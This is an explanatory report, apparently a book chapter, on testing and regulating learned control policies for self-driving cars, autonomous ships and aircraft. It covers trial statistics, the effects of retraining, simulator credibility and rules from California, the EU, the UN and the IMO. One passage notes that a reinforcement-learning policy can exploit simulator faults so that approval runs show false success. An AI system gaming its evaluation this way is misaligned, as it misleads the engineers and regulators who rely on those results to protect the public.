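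The other safeguards failed too. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid conflicts between the two systems. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and nobody else was in the car to notice because Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. The board blamed the driver's failure to watch the road and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor.

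Supervision can also fail when everyone is paying attention. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California, and that a second drone boat then struck it and vaulted over its deck. In another test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

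These accidents offer lessons about supervision, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the findings don't trace them to policies that learned by trial and error. A safety driver needs supervision as well, for example from a second person or a camera that detects inattention. The team should keep an independent braking system on unless they have a replacement that is at least as good. On the water, other vessels need to keep clear of a stalled drone boat, and the crew should physically disconnect a boat's propulsion before towing it.

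### What clean trials can prove

By the 3/n rule of thumb, 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A policy that fails once in 100 runs on average has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without failing.

A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. For driving, engineers can use distance instead of the number of runs. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing with 95% confidence that a policy does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

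The results of a supervised trial also depend on what the team counts as a failure. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 runs and the safety driver corrects 95% of these mistakes. The vehicle then crashes only once per 2,000 runs, and there is an 86% chance that 300 supervised runs will include no crashes. That clean record applies to the policy and the driver together. To judge the policy alone, the team can count every takeover as a failure, which may be too harsh, or use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

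By this calculation, 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight. This bound treats all the agents as one policy. If four agents had made five flights each, the bound for each would be 45%. The three runs on Interstate 24 were not fully independent, because the four RAV4s drove in the same line of traffic on the same morning.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

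A clean record applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so correcting one mistake can alter the policy's behaviour in unrelated situations. Suppose one version completes 300 clean runs, engineers retrain it, and the new version completes 30 clean runs. Based on those 30 runs alone, the new version could still fail in 9.5% of runs.

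The earlier record keeps some value if the two versions behave almost identically. Suppose that in every state the probabilities of their actions differ by at most δ, measured as a total variation distance. Over a run of T steps, their failure rates can then differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

The simulation lemma uses the same reasoning, but for a simulator error instead of a change of policy. A one-minute run at ten decisions a second has 600 steps, so with δ = 0.001 the failure rate could rise by as much as 45 percentage points. The real change is usually far smaller, but the earlier trials can't rule out a large one.

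Repeated retraining also gives a bad policy more chances to pass, so Dejavu shares one failure budget across all updates. If every version has a true failure rate of 5% per run, there is a 91% chance that at least one of ten versions completes 30 runs without a failure.

In the 100-car test, Nice and colleagues' fleet ran tens of software versions in five days, and only six ran on 50 or more cars. Lee and colleagues planned to use results less than 24 hours old to choose the next day's controller. This is an efficient way to develop software, but it leaves few miles for testing each version. Even if there had been no crashes, the full 22,752 miles could not have ruled out a crash rate as high as one per 7,600 miles. For a version that drove a twentieth of the distance, that rate would be one per 380 miles.

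Teams can reduce the work of retraining by replaying recorded situations through the new version before it drives. Any situation in which it chooses a very different action becomes a test case for simulation or the test track. However, the recordings contain only situations that earlier versions or human drivers got into, and a new policy may get into others. A safety-critical change therefore needs new trials on the vehicle, starting at the earliest stage that could reveal a fault in the changed part.

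## What regulators require before and during trials

Engineers themselves chose most of the trial stages described so far, but they also need permission to run trials on public roads, at sea and in the air.

A trial permission lets a team run an unproven vehicle under restrictions, while an approval lets a manufacturer sell a finished vehicle or put it into service. The new international rules for cars cover approval, so national or local authorities still grant permission for road trials.

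| | Roads | Ships | Civil aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a trial | National or state authorities | The ship's flag state | The aviation authority |
| Supervision | In California, a safety driver at first, then driverless tests | A human master who can intervene | Depends on the permission; the Citation had pilots aboard |
| Simulation as evidence | The EU accepts it for approval if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible | Supports full-scale tests but does not replace them | Supports flight tests |
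| Software changes after approval | The EU allows updates that authorities can identify | Some updates require a new survey | European guidance of 2024 covers only models that stay fixed after approval |

### Road trials in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for autonomous vehicles, announced a complete revision of its rules on 28 April (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California DMV, 2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to put its vehicles into service. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety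 case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash cannot rule out a rate of one crash per 16,700 miles. The phases depend on who is aboard and how far the vehicles have driven, so they don't by themselves prevent a company from retraining its policy. If it retrains nine times during a phase and splits the miles evenly, each of the ten versions gets only 5,000 miles.

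People can also supervise vehicles remotely. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, need a dedicated permit. Remote assistants, who help in other ways, need a driving licence but not this permit. Both must meet qualification and training standards. Public officials can send a message that requires vehicles to leave an area, for example during an emergency.

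Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must report collisions, stuck vehicles and driving system failures, though the details depend on the type of permit. Failure reports matter most for a learned policy because they can reveal a problem before it causes a crash.

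### Approval in the EU and under the UN rules

The EU uses type approval, in which an authority examines one vehicle type and the manufacturer can then build many copies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles used for transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route, or automated valet parking. It has been in force since 2022, but member states still decide how such vehicles may operate in traffic. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), took effect on 24 March 2026. It removed the limit on the number of valet-parking vehicles that authorities can approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

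An approved vehicle doesn't need a safety driver. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes an operator, aboard or remote, that person can request a stop but must not drive. A vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only when it is standing still. It therefore can't rely on a person taking the wheel while it is moving, as most of the trials in earlier sections did. The vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres.

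The United Nations rules are newer, and their status is less certain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that a UN vehicle standards forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted on 24 June, but the vote did not bring the regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, the regulation will enter into force in late January 2027.

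The forum also adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The US representative said in January that her government intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Both texts give more weight to the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than to tests with a fixed pass mark. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this choice in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits learned policies, because a policy can pass any short list of tests and still fail in a situation not on the list. The drawback is that much depends on how well the assessor can find gaps in the manufacturer's argument. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN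 Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* sensibly describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology works.

### How an assessor judges a simulator

Simulation has to supply much of the safety evidence because serious accidents are too rare to measure on the road. The EU regulation lets the manufacturer define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers.

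A manufacturer that relies on a virtual toolchain (the programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic) must show that the results are credible. The application for EU approval must describe the tools, summarise the credibility assessment, state the results and their uncertainty, and include a simulation handbook. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on the assessment, and the UNECE rules for driver assistance systems include an annex of principles for it.

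A manufacturer might want to show in simulation that its car stops for pedestrians who step into the road. It first defines the scope, for example dry and wet asphalt, speeds of up to 50 km/h and one type of tyre. Results for snow then don't count, however convincing the simulated snow looks. The scope also states what the simulator leaves out, such as brakes fading when they get hot.

The manufacturer then compares the simulator with physical tests. It chooses a measure and a tolerance in advance, for example an average error in stopping distance of at most half a metre. It brakes the real car ten times on a test track and repeats each run in the simulator. Engineers should not have used any of these runs to fit the simulator, because a simulator usually reproduces the runs it was fitted to better than new ones.

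Suppose the simulated car stops 0.3 metres shorter than the real one on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The simulator passes, but its error still limits how the manufacturer can use the results. Allowing for the average error plus two standard deviations, the real car could travel 0.7 metres further than the simulated one before stopping. A simulated run that ends one metre from the pedestrian therefore leaves a margin of 0.3 metres. A run that ends half a metre away should not count as a success, because the real car could hit the pedestrian. Ten pairs also give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a careful assessor would require a larger margin or more tests.

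Finally, the manufacturer has to control changes to the simulator and record the software version and settings that produced each result. If engineers replace the tyre model, they must repeat the braking comparison and every approval run that depended on it. If they only correct the colour of the sky, they can keep the braking comparison but may have to check the simulated camera again.

This procedure can miss an error if the physical tests leave out the relevant manoeuvres. The Kingfisher team's measurements were accurate, but they were taken at fixed thruster commands, so they could not reveal a limit on how fast the commands changed. Similarly, straight-line braking tests are poor evidence about a policy that brakes and swerves at the same time.

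If a manufacturer uses the same simulator for reinforcement learning and for approval, the policy may exploit the simulator's faults, and the approval runs would show the same false success as training. The learned policy should therefore be in control in some of the paired tests, and some of the evidence should come from a simulator in which it never trained.

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests under the planned UN rules. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these tests in simulation if they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. A proposal from the engineering association SAE, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), describes the tests as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, with an exception for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. An authority that uses the manufacturer's toolchain can catch false reporting but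 will reproduce any error in its physics.

The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and the drafters planned to refine it for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version is due to be adopted by July 2030 and to enter into force in January 2032. The IMO's road map allows the second date to be revised.

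The code applies only to cargo ships covered by the main international convention on safety at sea, which excludes warships and generally excludes cargo ships that are under 500 gross tonnage or stay in domestic waters. The code therefore does not cover the Kingfisher, the 17-ton vessel in *Sim2Sea* or the US Navy's drone boats. National or port authorities decide on trials of small civilian craft, and their requirements vary.

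The flag state (the country where the owner registers the ship) runs a five-step approval process for ships within the code: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The steps may overlap. During the second step, the applicant submits a plan for testing each autonomous function, including faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. A fallback state is a planned response for when the ship can no longer operate within its limits.

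Trials take place under a provisional certificate, which specifies the trial's area and period. The flag state can issue one before the full-scale test if the applicant has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. During the trial, the ship should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the one planned for service. The applicant can use simulation to get permission for a trial, but under the code, simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing".

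Every ship needs a human master who can intervene, whatever the mode of operation. Crew members and remote operators must always be ready to take over, with "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. The principle gives no figure in seconds, so the applicant and the flag state must work out how much time is enough for a given ship. A large vessel that takes several minutes to turn needs much earlier warnings than a harbour craft.

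The IMO has had separate interim guidelines for trials since 2019. They set out general principles, including that a trial should be at least as safe as existing rules require and that the organisers should inform others who might be affected. The guidelines are much less detailed than the new code.

A flag state can also authorise another organisation, usually a classification society, to issue the certificates. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them. One of them, the Norwegian society DNV, publishes recommended practices for assuring simulation models and systems that use AI. An applicant can use these to build its evidence, but they don't replace the full-scale tests the code requires.

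### Aircraft

The operator of an experimental civil aircraft needs special permission to fly it, such as a permit to fly in Europe or an experimental certificate in the United States. The permission can limit the crew, the area and the conditions. Military aircraft such as the X-62A fall under separate military rules.

Permission for a test flight is much easier to get than certification for everyday use. The learning controller on the Citation acted through an experimental fly-by-wire system that had gone through certification under the European rules for large aeroplanes, but that certification did not cover the controller. Engineers tested adaptive flight controllers on the X-15 research aircraft as early as the 1960s, yet Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had never certified one for use in national airspace. This may no longer have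 been true in late 2026.

They list several reasons for the difficulty. Engineers lack agreed specifications for adaptive controllers and struggle to prove that these controllers remain stable. Simulations often leave out nonlinear effects, and few tools exist for monitoring a controller as it adapts. Because an adaptive controller's settings depend on what has happened during the flight, tests have to cover the possible histories as well as the possible conditions. Evidence from one flight may not apply to the next, as it would for a conventional controller with the same settings on every flight.

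The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that engineers train beforehand and freeze for approval, not models that keep learning in service. Konatala and colleagues note that the guidance also covers only systems that assist people or work with them, not more autonomous ones. Their controller was outside the guidance on both counts. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which change.

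### Learning from operation and learning in operation

Engineers can retrain a policy on a fleet's recordings, as Ren and colleagues did with takeovers, and release it as a new version. All the rules discussed here can accommodate this, but they are much harder to apply to a policy that adjusts its own weights on the road or at sea.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to give the software relevant to approval an identification number and to use update procedures that comply with a separate UN regulation. After a collision, the vehicle's records must show which software was running. If the policy's weights change every minute, two cars with the same number can behave differently, and an investigator can no longer use the number to identify which policy caused the crash. The regulation's performance requirements don't explicitly prohibit learning on the road, but they are written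 for software that changes in identifiable steps and contain no separate procedure for a vehicle whose policy changes continually.

The IMO code is less clear about whether retraining requires a new survey. An additional survey should follow any major change, which may include an update that affects the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. A retrained steering policy could take a different route through traffic without affecting any of these. But after any software change, the operator should also re-evaluate the document that describes how the ship operates and, if that description changes, repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The safer reading is that a retrained policy needs at least this re-evaluation before it controls the ship.

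The code's chapter on software doesn't mention machine learning. Some of the code's design principles require software to be explainable and open to audit throughout its life, though another, that systems should be able to adapt to changing environments, could seem to favour learning at sea. Ships must also keep logs for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. A ship that learned during a voyage would have to store its changing weights as well as its sensor data, because both would be needed to reconstruct its decisions.

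### The case for strict version control, and the delay it causes

The main argument for approving one fixed version is that retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. An update also reaches a whole fleet at almost the same time, so a mistake in it can affect thousands of vehicles before anyone notices, whereas one human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers.

The argument against requiring approval is that a known fault continues to cause harm until a correction is approved. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and a fault causes one injury per 100,000 hours, or one every ten days. If approval takes 90 days, nine people are injured in the meantime.

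Releasing the correction immediately is also risky. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it introduces a fault ten times as harmful as the original, which the approval process would have caught and which otherwise goes unnoticed for the same 90 days. That fault would cause 90 injuries, so the expected number is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, half the 9 expected from waiting. At a 10% chance the two options are equal, and above that waiting is safer. But nobody knows this probability without testing the correction, which is the purpose of the approval process.

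A regulator can reduce the delay without giving up version control. The IMO code lets the flag state match reassessment to the size of the change, so a corrected display need not go through the same tests as a new collision-avoidance policy. An operator can also reduce the danger while it waits by lowering the speed limit or keeping vehicles off the roads where the fault occurs. In the example, halving injuries this way would make waiting as safe as an immediate release.

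The Citation's controller is meant to adapt within a minute of a fault in flight, so faster approval would not help. The alternative is to approve the learning algorithm together with fixed limits on what it can change. This would be comparatively easy for the model ship in Newfoundland, whose behaviour depended on a single learned number, because engineers could test the controller across that number's whole permitted range. A neural network with thousands of weights has too many combinations to test this way, so the regulator would have to rely on a fixed safety filter or backup controller. The approval would then be only as reliable as that component's model of the vehicle and its sensors.
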